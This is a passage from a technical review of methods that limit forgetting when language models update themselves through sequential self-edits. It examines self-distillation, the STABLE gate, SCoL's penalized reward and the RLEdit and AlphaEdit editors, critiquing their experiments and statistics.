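In a separate experiment with material closer to SEAL's, the model learned facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that occurred in 2025, after its original training had ended. On questions that asked for several details, it gave fully correct answers 89% of the time after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs. On questions that only indirectly depended on the articles, the scores were 98% and 80%. Training on the articles alone gave 9% and 7%, consistent with SEAL's poor results from raw passages. The group reports results on forgetting for the three skills but not for these facts.

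When the teacher's prompt contained only the article, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89% to 75%. A self-edit could supply the missing material. The model would read the passage, write questions and answers about it, and put them in the teacher's prompt alongside the passage. The outer loop could reward these questions and answers just as it now rewards lists of implications.

To isolate the effect of the student's own answers, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues ran another test on tool use. They kept the same teacher but trained the student to imitate answers the teacher had written in advance, as SEAL's inner update trains on self-edits written beforehand. Accuracy on the new task was higher than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning but consistently lower than with full self-distillation. This comparison didn't measure forgetting, so it doesn't show how much of the protection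 against forgetting depends on the student's answers.

Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and takes roughly four times as long. A six-hour round of SEAL's outer loop would take about a day if its inner updates slowed down by the same factor. The model also has to be good at using material in its prompt. In the chemistry test, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a model of three billion parameters, four points better with seven billion, and seven points better with fourteen billion. The student model sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, even though its own prompt contains no such text. Leaving the first few words of each answer out of the training loss mostly prevents this.

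### Distilling facts in five batches

The closest test on accumulating facts uses a teacher of the same kind, but trains on the teacher's answers instead of the student's. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää et al., 2026) presents each new fact in a short invented news story. The model writes questions that combine the fact with something it already knows, such as a question about the slogan of the company that a newly appointed executive leads. The model then acts as the teacher and answers the questions with the story in its prompt. A low-rank adapter learns to match the teacher's probabilities on these answers, usually without the story in the prompt.

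To test sequential updates, Gao and colleagues divided the edits into five batches and, after each one, tested Qwen3-32B on that batch and all earlier ones. Accuracy on earlier batches declined gradually, but the group calls the drop modest and saw no sudden collapse. This is some evidence against the view that the student must write the answers itself. The test is milder than SEAL's, though, because the model trains on all the facts in a batch together and only four updates follow the first batch.

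Their main experiment, in which all the facts train at once, suggests that the choice of training questions matters more than the use of distillation. Before any edits, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 96.5% of a set of questions about neighboring facts, whose answers should not have changed. Supervised fine-tuning on direct questions about the new facts reduced this to 52.7%. Distillation on direct questions left it at 61.2%, and distillation on questions that combine new and old knowledge left it at 83.3%. The model answered without written-out reasoning, and the new facts were deliberately false and contradicted what it had learned. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that the text of a later edit strongly affects how much earlier knowledge survives. A self-edit made of questions that combine new and old knowledge might therefore protect other knowledge better than a plain list of implications,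 even with the same inner update.

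## STABLE: testing each self-edit before it is merged

Replay, regularization and self-distillation all change how a model trains on a self-edit. A *gate* instead tests the finished adapter before the merge. If the adapter damages too much earlier knowledge, the program either weakens it before merging or discards it. Hoy and Celik, of the University of Miami, built a gate called STABLE in October 2025. According to their code page, they left SEAL's reinforcement learning unmodified, so the gate can stop a harmful self-edit but doesn't teach the model to write less harmful ones.

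### How the gate decides

The experimenter first chooses a measure of forgetting, f, and a budget, ε, which is the most forgetting she will accept from one edit. The passages from earlier edits serve as *anchors*. The program has the model answer questions about them with and without the new adapter, and computes f from the results. It then follows three rules:

1. If f is at most ε, merge the adapter at full strength.
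2. Otherwise, multiply the adapter's weight change by a factor s, and look for the largest s between 0.1 and 1 that brings f within the budget.
3. If no such s exists, reject the edit and keep the old weights.

Suppose the model has learned four passages with five questions each and answers 10 of these 20 questions correctly. The budget is a drop of 7 percentage points. With the fifth adapter at full strength, the model answers only 8 correctly, so f is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, which is over the budget. The program now runs a binary search, which halves the remaining range after each trial. Hoy and Celik allow five trials per edit:

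| Trial | Strength s | Correct answers | f | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 9 | 0.05 | yes |
| 2 | 0.78 | 8 | 0.10 | no |
| 3 | 0.66 | 9 | 0.05 | yes |
| 4 | 0.72 | 9 | 0.05 | yes |
| 5 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.10 | no |

The program merges the adapter at 72% of its strength. The gate doesn't check whether the model still learns the fifth passage at that strength.

The budget is a coarse limit because there are so few anchor questions. At the second edit there is only one anchor passage, so a single lost answer lowers the score by about 20 points, and neither a 7% nor a 10% budget allows any net loss. By the eighth edit there are about 35 anchor questions, and the two budgets allow a net loss of two and three answers, respectively. Only the net loss counts, so a newly correct answer about one passage can offset a lost answer about another.

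The budget also seems to apply to each edit separately. In one setting, Hoy and Celik allowed a drift of 0.7 bits per token, but the final model had drifted 1.56 bits from the original. The gate presumably compared the model after each edit with the model just before it. Seven edits that each lower the score by slightly less than 7 points could then all pass and together lower it by almost 49 points.

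Testing takes more computation as the stream of edits gets longer. At the hundredth edit, testing the full-strength adapter would require answers to about 495 anchor questions, and each trial of the search would require another 495. Hoy and Celik list this overhead among the limitations of their method.

### Three measures of forgetting

The first measure is the drop in correct answers, which Hoy and Celik call "exact match". As in SEAL, however, a language model does the grading, so an answer doesn't have to match the reference word for word. If the accuracy on the anchor questions is a₀ without the new adapter and a₁ with it,

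f = max(0, a₀ − a₁).

The second is the loss of confidence, in bits per token. Each version of the model writes its own answers, and the program computes how improbable that version found its own tokens:

bits = −(1/T) · Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ),

where T is the number of tokens and p(xₜ) is the probability that the model gave to token t. The measure f is the increase in bits, or zero if there is none. A budget of 0.08 bits requires the model to stay about 95% as confident as before, since 2^−0.08 is 0.946. But a model can be confidently wrong. If an edit changed the year of the Harrow Bridge from 1931 to 1913 and the model gave the wrong year with equal confidence, this measure would register no forgetting at all.

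The third is the KL divergence from the edited model to the earlier one, estimated on text that the edited model writes:

f = (1/T) · Σₜ [log₂ p₁(xₜ) − log₂ p₀(xₜ)].

Here p₁ is the probability with the new adapter and p₀ the probability without it. Suppose the edited model gives "1913" a probability of 0.8, up from 0.05 before the edit. If the year is one token, it contributes log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If the answer has eight tokens and the other seven are as probable as before, f is 0.5. A correction from 1913 to 1931 with the same probabilities would also give 0.5, so f alone doesn't show whether an edit has damaged an answer or repaired it. The two probability-based measures have the advantage of needing no reference answers.

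### Results in six settings

Hoy and Celik tested two budgets for each measure on Qwen2.5-7B. Every setting had 12 runs, and every run applied self-edits for eight randomly drawn passages. The first edit has no anchors and always passes, which leaves seven decisions per run and 84 per setting. After the eighth edit, Hoy and Celik tested the model on all eight passages and added up the changes from the unedited model's accuracy. The percentages in this table are averages per passage, calculated from their totals:

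| Measure and budget | Unedited model | After eight edits | Sum of eight changes | Full strength / shrunk / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop, 7% | 33.5% | 38.5% | +0.397 | 43 / 41 / 0 |
| Accuracy drop, 10% | 33.7% | 37.8% | +0.330 | 51 / 33 / 0 |
| Extra bits, 0.08 | 32.2% | 34.9% | +0.216 | 34 / 50 / 0 |
| Extra bits, 0.06 | 33.3% | 35.1% | +0.147 | 23 / 59 / 2 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 | 32.6% | 34.5% | +0.154 | 60 / 15 / 9 |
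| KL divergence, 0.5 | 32.0% | 29.5% | −0.201 | 42 / 25 / 17 |

The best result is an average gain of about five percentage points per passage, a 15% improvement over the unedited model's score. The paper's conclusion calls it a 40% improvement, but that figure comes from adding up the gains on eight passages (+0.397). The main text also reports only the better of the two budgets for each measure. The other results appear only in an appendix, which shows that the model ended up less accurate under the stricter KL budget than it was before any edits.

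Even the best gain, a summed score of +0.397, is uncertain. The standard errors for single passages are mostly between 0.05 and 0.10. If the scores before and after editing were independent, the standard error of the summed gain would be about 0.29, putting the gain less than 1.5 standard errors from zero. The true error is probably smaller because both scores come from the same passages, but Hoy and Celik don't report an error for the difference. The unedited model's total also varies from 2.559 to 2.697 between settings, although they seem to use the same passages. That 0.138 difference is nearly as large as the gain from editing in two of the six settings.

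The edits the KL gate shrank kept about 90% of their strength on average, which suggests a small reduction was usually enough. Yet the gate rejected 26 edits outright across the two budgets, so those adapters must have exceeded the budget even when scaled down to about a tenth of their strength. This may be because a few tokens dominate the KL estimate. Hoy and Celik report extreme values where the earlier model gave almost no probability to a token that the edited model generated, and they excluded these outliers from their drift statistics.

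### The missing ungated run

Hoy and Celik conclude that "gating effectively mitigates forgetting". To test this, they would need a second set of runs on the same passages with every adapter merged at full strength, but their tables contain no such runs. They compare gated models only with the unedited model, which measures the combined effect of learning and forgetting. The 7% accuracy gate would have prevented a large loss if the ungated model had finished at 25%, but would have done more harm than good if it had finished at 42%.

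Results from other papers can't replace a control run without the gate. Zweiger and colleagues applied eight edits in sequence without a gate, but in different runs, and they describe the decline without giving its size. Wang and colleagues include ordinary sequential fine-tuning among their baselines, but with a different version of the model and much longer streams. The control should be easy to run with STABLE's public code, since a budget too large for any edit to exceed would turn the gate off. The STABLE paper doesn't include such a run, and a May 2026 copy of the code page showed only a single commit.

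Hoy and Celik's tables give some reason to doubt that there was much forgetting to prevent, because the model may have learned little from each edit. The eighth passage is the last one edited, so its final score is also its accuracy immediately after the edit. Averaged over the six settings, this score was only 1.5 points above the unedited model's. In SEAL's single-edit tests, self-edits added 7 points before reinforcement learning and 14 after it. Shrinking the adapters doesn't fully explain the difference, because the KL gate with a budget of 0.7 merged 11 of its 12 eighth edits at full strength, yet accuracy on that passage rose by only 1.9 points. On average, the first four passages of a run finished 1.3 points above their starting level, and the last four finished 3.0 points above it. These averages are noisy, with 12 runs per setting.

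The training settings may have contributed. Hoy and Celik used a learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate Wang and colleagues used for their inner updates. Both groups made ten passes through the data. Large updates early in a run might have left the model harder to train by the eighth edit.

### Separating the gate from the test

The accuracy gate's lead over the bits and KL gates could partly reflect selection on the test material rather than reduced forgetting. Its anchor questions cover passages 1 to 7, and questions about the same passages count toward the final score. The search can try up to six strengths of an adapter and keeps one that preserves the answers to the anchor questions. Some adapters will pass by luck or because of the questions' exact wording. Using half of each passage's questions for the gate and the other half for the final score would remove this problem.

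A later system uses separate problems to select edits and to test the result. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B write programs that construct low-rank weight changes directly, without fine-tuning. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote eight candidates, and the system scored each on 500 mathematics problems that the model could not read. It merged the best candidate if that one improved the score. Accuracy rose by 2.50 points on these problems but by only 1.45 points on another 500 that were not used for selection.

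A gap like this is to be expected when edits are chosen by their gate score, though with 500 problems in each set it could also be chance. One of the four merged edits improved the gate score by 0.10 points, which is two more correct answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li don't report an ungated run either, and their gate tests for improvement on new problems of the same kind, not for damage to earlier edits.

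A control for STABLE should also check whether testing each edit helps, or whether shrinking the adapters is enough. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes merging four publicly available adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A naive merge lowered the model's score by 10.5 points on a mathematics test and 18.3 on a programming test, while adding the adapters at half strength kept performance within a standard error of the original model's. These tests measured abilities the model already had, so they don't show how much it still learned from the weakened adapters. But a fixed reduction needs no anchor questions or search. If STABLE multiplied every adapter by 0.84, roughly the average strength under its 7% accuracy gate, and got the same result, the gate's decisions would add nothing.

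### Similar drift, different accuracy

STABLE's more useful finding suggests that models with similar KL divergence from the original can differ in accuracy. The divergence between the original and final models was 1.39 bits per token under the 7% accuracy gate and 1.46 under the stricter KL gate, while accuracy on the eight passages was 38.5% under the accuracy gate and 29.5% under the KL gate. This accuracy difference would be a little over two standard errors if the scores were independent, but it is also the largest difference among six settings, so it is suggestive rather than firm. It is consistent with the mixed evidence on whether KL divergence can rank one supervised update against another.

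Drift could differ from accuracy loss because learning a new fact requires some drift, so the total includes the changes the edits were supposed to make as well as any damage. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) separates intended changes from damage by measuring drift on each task's own inputs, starting from the model as it was right after learning that task. The paper measured changes in the model's internal activity rather than KL divergence, and compared three ways of updating a model on seven tasks in sequence. Drift measured this way had a rank correlation with forgetting of 0.85 on one model and 0.71 on a second, whereas drift on general text did not account for forgetting. The equivalent for STABLE would be to save the model's answers about each passage right after its edit and measure later drift from those answers.

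Accuracy on earlier passages isn't a complete safeguard either. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) reports cases in which drift on a fixed reference set revealed harmful changes that task scores did not show. Like the accuracy matrix, STABLE's anchors don't detect damage to abilities such as arithmetic. A gate could reduce this risk by testing both accuracy on earlier passages and drift on a fixed set of unrelated prompts, whose outputs a self-edit should not change.

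## SCoL: a reward that subtracts forgetting

SCoL, which Wang and colleagues at Georgia Tech described in May 2026, subtracts the damage to earlier passages from the reward instead of testing each update with a gate. Zweiger and colleagues had left this kind of reward shaping to later work. The model has less to decide than in SEAL, because it chooses only which of its layers each update may change. A frozen SEAL-trained model wrote the training text beforehand, so the penalty can't affect what that text contains.

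### One training round

The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each round begins with a stream of 50 SQuAD passages, each with its ready-made list of implications. Suppose the Harrow Bridge passage comes thirty-first. The running model, which has already been through 30 updates, reads the passage, the implications and a request to name up to ten layers that matter most for storing this knowledge. It might answer "27, 26, 24, 21, 15". The round then continues as follows:

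1. The model writes ten such lists, with enough randomness that they usually differ.
2. For each list, the training program copies the running model, attaches rank-32 adapters to the named layers, and trains them on the implications and the passage. The ten candidates differ only in which layers they change.
3. Each updated copy answers the questions about the new passage and all 30 earlier ones. Another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grades the answers, and the program computes a reward.
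4. The program merges the adapters of the candidate with the highest reward, discards the other nine, and moves on to passage 32.

After the fiftieth passage, the program goes back to the model from which the round began and trains it to prefer the lists that earned higher rewards. Ten candidates form 45 pairs per passage, and the program keeps those pairs whose rewards differ by at least 0.05. It then applies *identity preference optimization* (IPO), which minimizes the following loss for each pair:

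(log [π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)] − log [π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)] − 1/(2β))².

Here a⁺ is the better list and a⁻ the worse one, π is the probability the model in training gives a list, and π₀ is the probability the model gave that list at the start of the round. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.5, so the target 1/(2β) is 1. If the model was equally likely to write either list at the start, training aims to make the better one e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other, and no more. Fine-tuning on winning lists has no such limit, and in early experiments it soon led the model to repeat a few lists.

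The improved model starts the second and final round with 50 new passages. As in SEAL's outer loop, it keeps only the change in how it picks layers, and none of the content of the earlier passages. At evaluation, the model writes one list for each passage, and the program merges the resulting update without scoring it.

### Why the stream has to be simulated

Any reward for retention requires a model that already holds earlier edits. In SCoL, each merged update also changes the model that chooses the next layers. If update 31 weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, the model might choose worse layers for passage 32 or fail to write a valid list.

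The simulation still differs from the evaluation in two ways. The evaluation stream has 100 passages, twice as many as a training round, so its second half takes the model further from its starting weights than any training stream did. The program also keeps the best of ten updates during training but makes only one at evaluation, so the running model is probably in better condition during training than at the same point in the evaluation.

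Another limitation is that each preference pair compares only the rewards that two candidates earn immediately, although Wang and colleagues define their objective as the sum of rewards over the whole stream. A list of layers is therefore rewarded for preserving earlier passages, but not for storing the new passage where later updates would preserve it. This may matter little if the choice of layers behaves like the training text in the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, where only the later updates clearly affected how well a fact survived. Nobody has run the same test for the choice of layers.

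### The reward formula

For passage t in the stream, the reward is

r = Accₜ − λ · (1/(t−1)) · Σₛ (bₛ − Accₛ).

Accₜ is the candidate's accuracy on the new passage. The sum runs over the t − 1 earlier passages, where Accₛ is the candidate's current accuracy on passage s and bₛ is the model's accuracy on it right after learning it. The second term is λ times the mean drop in accuracy since the model learned each passage.

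Suppose candidate A scores 0.60 on the new passage with a mean drop of 0.10 on the old ones, while candidate B scores 0.55 with no drop. A's reward is 0.60 − 0.10λ and B's is 0.55, so A's reward is higher only when λ is below 0.5. At λ = 1, the value Wang and colleagues used, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.55. They compared this value only with λ = 0, so their results don't show whether a larger or smaller penalty would work better.

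The example uses finer scores than the real test can produce. With about five questions per passage, one more correct answer about the Harrow Bridge raises the reward by 0.20. Because there are 30 earlier passages, one lost answer about any of them lowers their mean score by only 0.20/30, or less than 0.007. At λ = 1, one new correct answer therefore offsets the loss of 30 old ones, rising to 49 by the last passage of the round. For every answer to count equally, λ would have to equal t − 1, which grows with the stream.

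This suggests that the penalty mostly breaks ties. Five questions allow only six scores, so some of the ten candidates must tie on the new passage, and the penalty then determines which of them the program merges. It has less influence on the preference training, because a pair with equal new accuracy is kept only if the mean drops differ by at least 0.05, which at passage 31 means eight answers out of 150.

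As with STABLE's accuracy gate, gains on old passages offset losses. If the score on one earlier passage falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and the score on another rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the changes cancel out in the mean drop. Setting negative drops to zero before averaging would prevent this. Catching losses within a passage would require tracking individual answers, as Cho and colleagues do.

### Results on 100 passages

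All the methods in the table used the same training text and learning rate. "Sequential fine-tuning" is the baseline that Wang and colleagues label SEAL. It merges one update after another without selecting layers, so it presumably changes all 28 layers.

| Method | Layers updated | Immediate accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | none | 28.17% | |
| All 100 passages together | all 28 | 26.52% | |
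| Sequential fine-tuning | all 28 | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| Fixed rule | last 10 | 28.78% | 20.10% |
| SCoL without penalty (λ = 0) | up to 10, chosen by the model | 34.30% | 14.64% |
| SCoL with penalty (λ = 1) | up to 10, chosen by the model | 35.40% | 20.46% |

The penalty raised retention by 5.8 percentage points. The standard errors are 1.3 points with the penalty and 1.6 without it, so the difference is nearly three times its standard error of about 2.1 points. Immediate accuracy also rose, but only by about half a standard error. These standard errors come from repeating the inner updates three times, apparently without repeating the outer loop, so repeating the preference training with different random choices could give a different result.

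Every sequential method ended below the unedited model's 28.17%, and sequential fine-tuning did too badly to be a useful baseline. Right after training on a passage, the model answered an average of 13.70% of the questions about it correctly, fewer than the unedited model did without that training. The model had suffered general damage, so its 1.30% retention is weak evidence of how one passage interferes with another. The amount of training may be part of the reason for the damage. Each passage comes with up to 30 lines of implications, so ten epochs on the passage and its implications take up to 310 steps, or 31,000 over the stream.

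The joint baseline is also suspiciously weak. Wang and colleagues call it an upper bound, yet it scored below the unedited model. They suggest that the model learned the material as statements and couldn't retrieve it when asked questions. But Zweiger and colleagues gained 11 points by training on the same kind of text for 200 passages at once. Zweiger and colleagues used the base version of the model, a higher learning rate and fewer passes, so the weak baseline seems at least as likely to come from poor settings as from the format of the text.

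### What the penalty contributed

Much of SCoL's advantage over sequential fine-tuning does not depend on the penalty. Confining every update to the last ten layers, with no outer loop or reward, raised retention from 1.30% to 20.10%. SCoL's retention is 20.46%, and the difference of 0.36 points is far less than its standard error. SCoL clearly beats this fixed rule in immediate accuracy, 35.40% compared with 28.78%, but SCoL without the penalty has nearly all of that advantage.

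So learning to choose layers improved immediate accuracy, but without a penalty the model retained less than it would have under the fixed rule. Adding the penalty restored the lost retention. The changes over the two training rounds are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues report that retention fell steadily without the penalty and stayed almost level with it. Both variants begin from the same untrained model, which must therefore already have retained about 20%. The penalty kept the outer loop from making forgetting worse, but it did little to reduce the initial forgetting.

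One reason may be that the model's prompt doesn't mention earlier passages. It contains the new passage and the implications, and asks for the layers that would best memorize them. The model can learn that some layers are generally safer to update than others, but it has no direct way to detect that an update about one bridge could make it forget what it learned about another. Such a general preference is close to a fixed rule, and both versions of SCoL did choose layer 27, the last one, most often, and rarely chose layers 8 and 9.

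The learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout the table, so it can't explain the differences there. Zweiger and colleagues used 10⁻³ in the original SEAL experiments and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers, so SCoL's results over 100 edits can't be plotted on the same curve as SEAL's over eight.

The table doesn't include sequential fine-tuning of all layers at a lower learning rate. Updating 28 layers instead of ten changes more of the model in each step, and a smaller step might have had the same benefit as leaving 18 layers alone. Cho and colleagues showed how much the learning rate can matter when they trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on a stance-detection task. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the model kept only 33% of its previously correct answers on other tasks and got slightly worse at the new one. At 10⁻⁷, it kept 97%, and accuracy on the new task rose by 12 points. They trained all the weights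 rather than adapters, so these rates don't carry over to SCoL, and each result is the average of only two runs.

A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ doesn't necessarily cause severe forgetting when every layer changes. O'Neill and colleagues used the same rate on all layers of a smaller model, which still retained 46% after 20 merges when the training text was varied. Their stream was only a fifth as long, but the comparison also suggests that the training text matters, and SCoL's model can't change that text. A penalty that influenced both what the model writes and where it stores it might have a larger effect than the 5.8 points here.

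Picking the best of ten doesn't directly inflate SCoL's scores either, since it happens only during training. But it complicates the comparison between λ = 1 and λ = 0, because the penalty affects both which list the model learns to prefer and which update the program merges. The version with the penalty therefore trains on a less damaged model. An experimenter could separate the two effects by using the penalty to choose the merged updates in both versions and leaving it out of the preference pairs in one.

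### Finer choices and longer training

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller units. In one version, the model chose between each layer's attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and its feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In two others, it chose among the 196 individual weight matrices.

| Units and limit | Immediate, λ = 0 | Immediate, λ = 1 | Retention, λ = 0 | Retention, λ = 1 |
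|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 28 layers | 34.30% | 35.40% | 14.64% | 20.46% |
| 20 of 56 half-layers | 36.61% | 35.10% | 19.45% | 20.21% |
| 70 of 196 matrices | 31.40% | 24.70% | 14.50% | 16.60% |
| 100 of 196 matrices | 29.50% | 29.80% | 17.00% | 20.00% |

Retention was higher with the penalty in all four versions, which makes it more likely that the effect is real. But the average difference is 2.9 points, half the main result, and with half-layers it is close to zero. When the model could choose up to 70 matrices, immediate accuracy was 6.7 points lower with the penalty. The group attributes the weak results for single matrices to the difficulty of writing such long lists correctly.

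They also compared IPO with two other ways to train the model on its scored lists. Every run used one round and the penalty. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) also learns from pairs, but its loss keeps rewarding a wider gap between the better and worse lists. ReST fine-tunes on the best lists, much like SEAL's outer loop. The table gives the range over all the settings they tried. Its retention scores are defined differently from those above, so the two aren't comparable.

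| Algorithm | Settings tried | Immediate accuracy | Retention (other definition) | Different lists for 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 4 | 33.9–38.0% | 54.3–74.4% | 65–81 |
| DPO | 2 | 33.7–35.9% | 42.2–66.3% | 77–83 |
| ReST | 3 | 12.9–41.0% | 27.3–74.2% | 14–67 |

Wang and colleagues prefer IPO because it combined good accuracy with varied lists. ReST was less consistent. One setting had both the highest immediate accuracy and the lowest retention, and another produced only 14 different lists and used the same one for 61 of the 100 passages. But with its lowest learning rate, ReST reached 35.9% immediate accuracy and a retention score of 74.2%, about as good as any IPO run. The main evidence for IPO is therefore that its results depend less on the settings.

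IPO didn't keep the lists varied for long, either. When training continued for two more rounds, the number of different lists fell from 82 to 5 with the penalty and from 85 to 33 without it. (One table in the paper swaps these labels, but the text and another table support this reading.) Immediate accuracy held up at 36.5% and 39.1%, respectively. With only five lists for 100 passages, SCoL had nearly become a fixed rule. The half-layer version with the penalty still wrote 99 different lists in the third round, but its immediate accuracy dropped from 35.1% to 6.7%. Two rounds therefore look as much like a lucky stopping point as a finished method, and the paper describes them as early stopping.

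### What the Fisher information shows

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the chosen layers were the most sensitive ones. For each passage, they computed the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and added up the values within each layer. If the model chooses ten layers, the score is the share of them that are among the ten with the highest totals.

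Random choices would score 35.7%, or 10 out of 28. SCoL scored 45.1% with the penalty and 41.0% without it, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.3 points. In a list of ten layers, these scores correspond to about 4.5 matches with the penalty, 4.1 without it and 3.6 by chance.

The group concludes that SCoL directs learning to sensitive layers while limiting interference. The first claim has some support, but their measurement does not test the second. They computed the Fisher information on the implications of the new passage, so a high value marks a layer where a small change strongly affects how well the model predicts the new text, which makes it a good place to learn quickly. To test interference, they could compute the Fisher information on the earlier passages, as elastic weight consolidation does with old tasks, and check whether SCoL avoids the layers where it is high.

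Part of the match could also come from the model naming the same layers regardless of the passage. If the last layer is among the most sensitive for almost every passage, a model that always names it will beat chance without adapting to the passage. The paper doesn't give the score of the last-ten rule, which would show how much of the 45.1% this explains.

### Long documents without questions

Most text doesn't come with questions and reference answers. For such text, Wang and colleagues replace accuracy with likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the text. Let p be the model just before an update and p′ the model after it. The gain on the new text c is

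u = log p′(c) − log p(c),

and the forgetting term, with averages over all earlier texts x, is

f = mean[(log p(x) − log p′(x)) / |log p(x)|] · mean|log p(x)|.

The reward is u − λf, where the penalty f is the average proportional loss in log-likelihood on earlier texts, multiplied by the mean size of their log-likelihoods to return it to the scale of u. Suppose two earlier texts have log-likelihoods of −100 and −300. If the first falls to −110, its proportional loss is 10% and the average over both is 5%. Multiplying by the mean size of 200 gives f = 10. If the second falls by the same amount instead, to −310, f is only 3.3. Using proportional losses is meant to keep a few texts from dominating the penalty because of their scale. This version measures losses relative to the model just before the update, while the version with questions measures them from the time when each text was new.

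Measuring likelihood can miss forgetting that questions would reveal. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability their model assigned to a plain statement of each fact. After 20 updates with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In the median case, it still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from learning the fact. A penalty based on likelihood would have registered a loss of about a third of that gain, even though the model could no longer answer any of the questions about the fact.

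The group tested this reward on LongBench v2, a collection of long documents with multiple-choice questions. They cut each document into segments of 2,048 tokens, had the model learn the segments in order, and asked the question at the end without showing the text. Training used only documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The evaluation covered 40 documents of that length and 20 that were up to twice as long:

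| Method | 16,000–32,000 tokens | 32,000–64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| Whole document in the prompt | 38.0% | 35.5% |
| Summary in the prompt | 39.3% | 36.0% |
| Training on the whole document at once | 39.5% | 41.5% |
| Sequential fine-tuning, all layers | 36.5% | 23.0% |
| SCoL | 42.3% | 37.0% |

SCoL's lead over sequential fine-tuning grows from 5.8 points to 14, as expected if longer streams cause more forgetting. But the test is so small that one document is worth 2.5 points in the first column and 5 in the second. SCoL's lead over joint training on the shorter documents therefore amounts to about one document. The reported standard errors, between 0.4 and 1.0 points, are too small to include variation from the choice of test documents. They probably reflect only the variation from sampling ten answers to each question.

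On the shorter documents, joint training gave the model a better average log-likelihood than SCoL did (−1.26 versus −1.44), but SCoL answered more questions correctly. Sequential fine-tuning had a much worse log-likelihood than either, at −2.32.

These results don't isolate the penalty's effect, because Wang and colleagues ran neither SCoL with λ = 0 nor the last-ten rule on LongBench v2. Sequential fine-tuning changed all 28 layers, while SCoL changed at most ten. On the SQuAD stream, that restriction alone produced nearly all of SCoL's retention.

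## RLEdit and HiEdit: trained editors over thousands of edits

SCoL's stream of 100 passages is short by the standards of *model editing*, a field in which researchers change individual facts in a language model. One system, RLEdit, has made 20,000 such changes to the same model. A small separate network, the *editor*, computes a weight change for each fact, so the language model doesn't write any training text. The reward that trains the editor includes a term for earlier edits.

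### How RLEdit scores earlier edits

Each edit gives the model a new answer to a short question, such as "Bethlehem Steel" for the question of which corporation built the ship USS Leedstown. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats a stream of such edits as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the current language model and the new fact. The editor receives this state as the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use to teach the new answer. As its action, the editor computes a weight change from that gradient, and the program adds this change directly to the model.

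The reward is the negative of a sum of errors. For a single fact i, the error is

ℓᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ · KLᵢ,

where xᵢ is a rewording of the question and yᵢ is the new answer. KLᵢ is the KL divergence between the original and edited models on an unrelated question, so the editor loses reward when it disturbs other knowledge. The reward for edit t is then

rₜ = −(ℓₜ + Σᵢ 0.95^(t−i) · ℓᵢ + η‖Δₜ‖²).

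The sum runs over the ten edits before t, and the last term penalizes large changes Δₜ to the model's weights. The most recent earlier edit has a weight of 0.95, the tenth most recent has 0.60, and older edits have none. The ten weights add up to 7.6, compared with 1 for the new fact. In SCoL's reward, all the earlier passages together have the same weight as the new one.

The term also counts the current error on each earlier fact, not the increase since the model learned it, so the editor loses reward for facts it never taught properly as well as facts the model has forgotten. The paper's formula measures this error using the weights before the current edit, but its pseudocode uses the weights after it. Only the pseudocode version directly penalizes the editor for damage caused by the current edit.

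During training, RLEdit's editor processes a whole stream of sample edits before Li and colleagues sum the rewards and update its weights. They can differentiate this sum directly, unlike SEAL's reward, because RLEdit's errors depend smoothly on the editor's output.

### Removing the term for earlier edits

Li and colleagues tested the term for earlier edits by training editors without it and applying 2,000 edits in 20 batches of 100. Across three language models and three datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 percentage point on the edited questions and 2.0 points on reworded ones. Removing the reinforcement learning over whole streams reduced accuracy far more. For Llama-3-8B on ZsRE, a collection of short factual questions, accuracy on the edited questions fell from 88.7% to 0.6%.

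Li and colleagues call the term a key factor in RLEdit's ability to handle more than 10,000 edits, but they tested removing it only in streams of 2,000 edits. If each step handles one batch, the ten-step window covers up to half of such a stream. They also averaged accuracy over all 2,000 edits, so the test doesn't show how much the term protected the earliest ones. The other parts of the reward may have partly protected those edits, since they discourage large changes and changes that affect unrelated questions.

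### AlphaEdit and longer streams

AlphaEdit protects chosen knowledge without any reward, by restricting the directions an update can use. The columns of a matrix K₀ are the inputs that a layer receives for the protected knowledge. AlphaEdit multiplies each change Δ to the layer's weights W by a projection P for which PK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for those inputs does not change. In the two-bridge example, protecting the Harrow question at (1, 0) leaves only the second direction free, so the new edit has to use that direction, as it did with replay. O-LoRA keeps each new adapter orthogonal to the directions of earlier adapters, whereas AlphaEdit derives its restriction from the inputs themselves. But the guarantee covers only the inputs in K₀, and *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these typically stay fixed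 throughout the stream. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits only with a softer penalty, and adding every edit to K₀ would leave less and less room for new ones.

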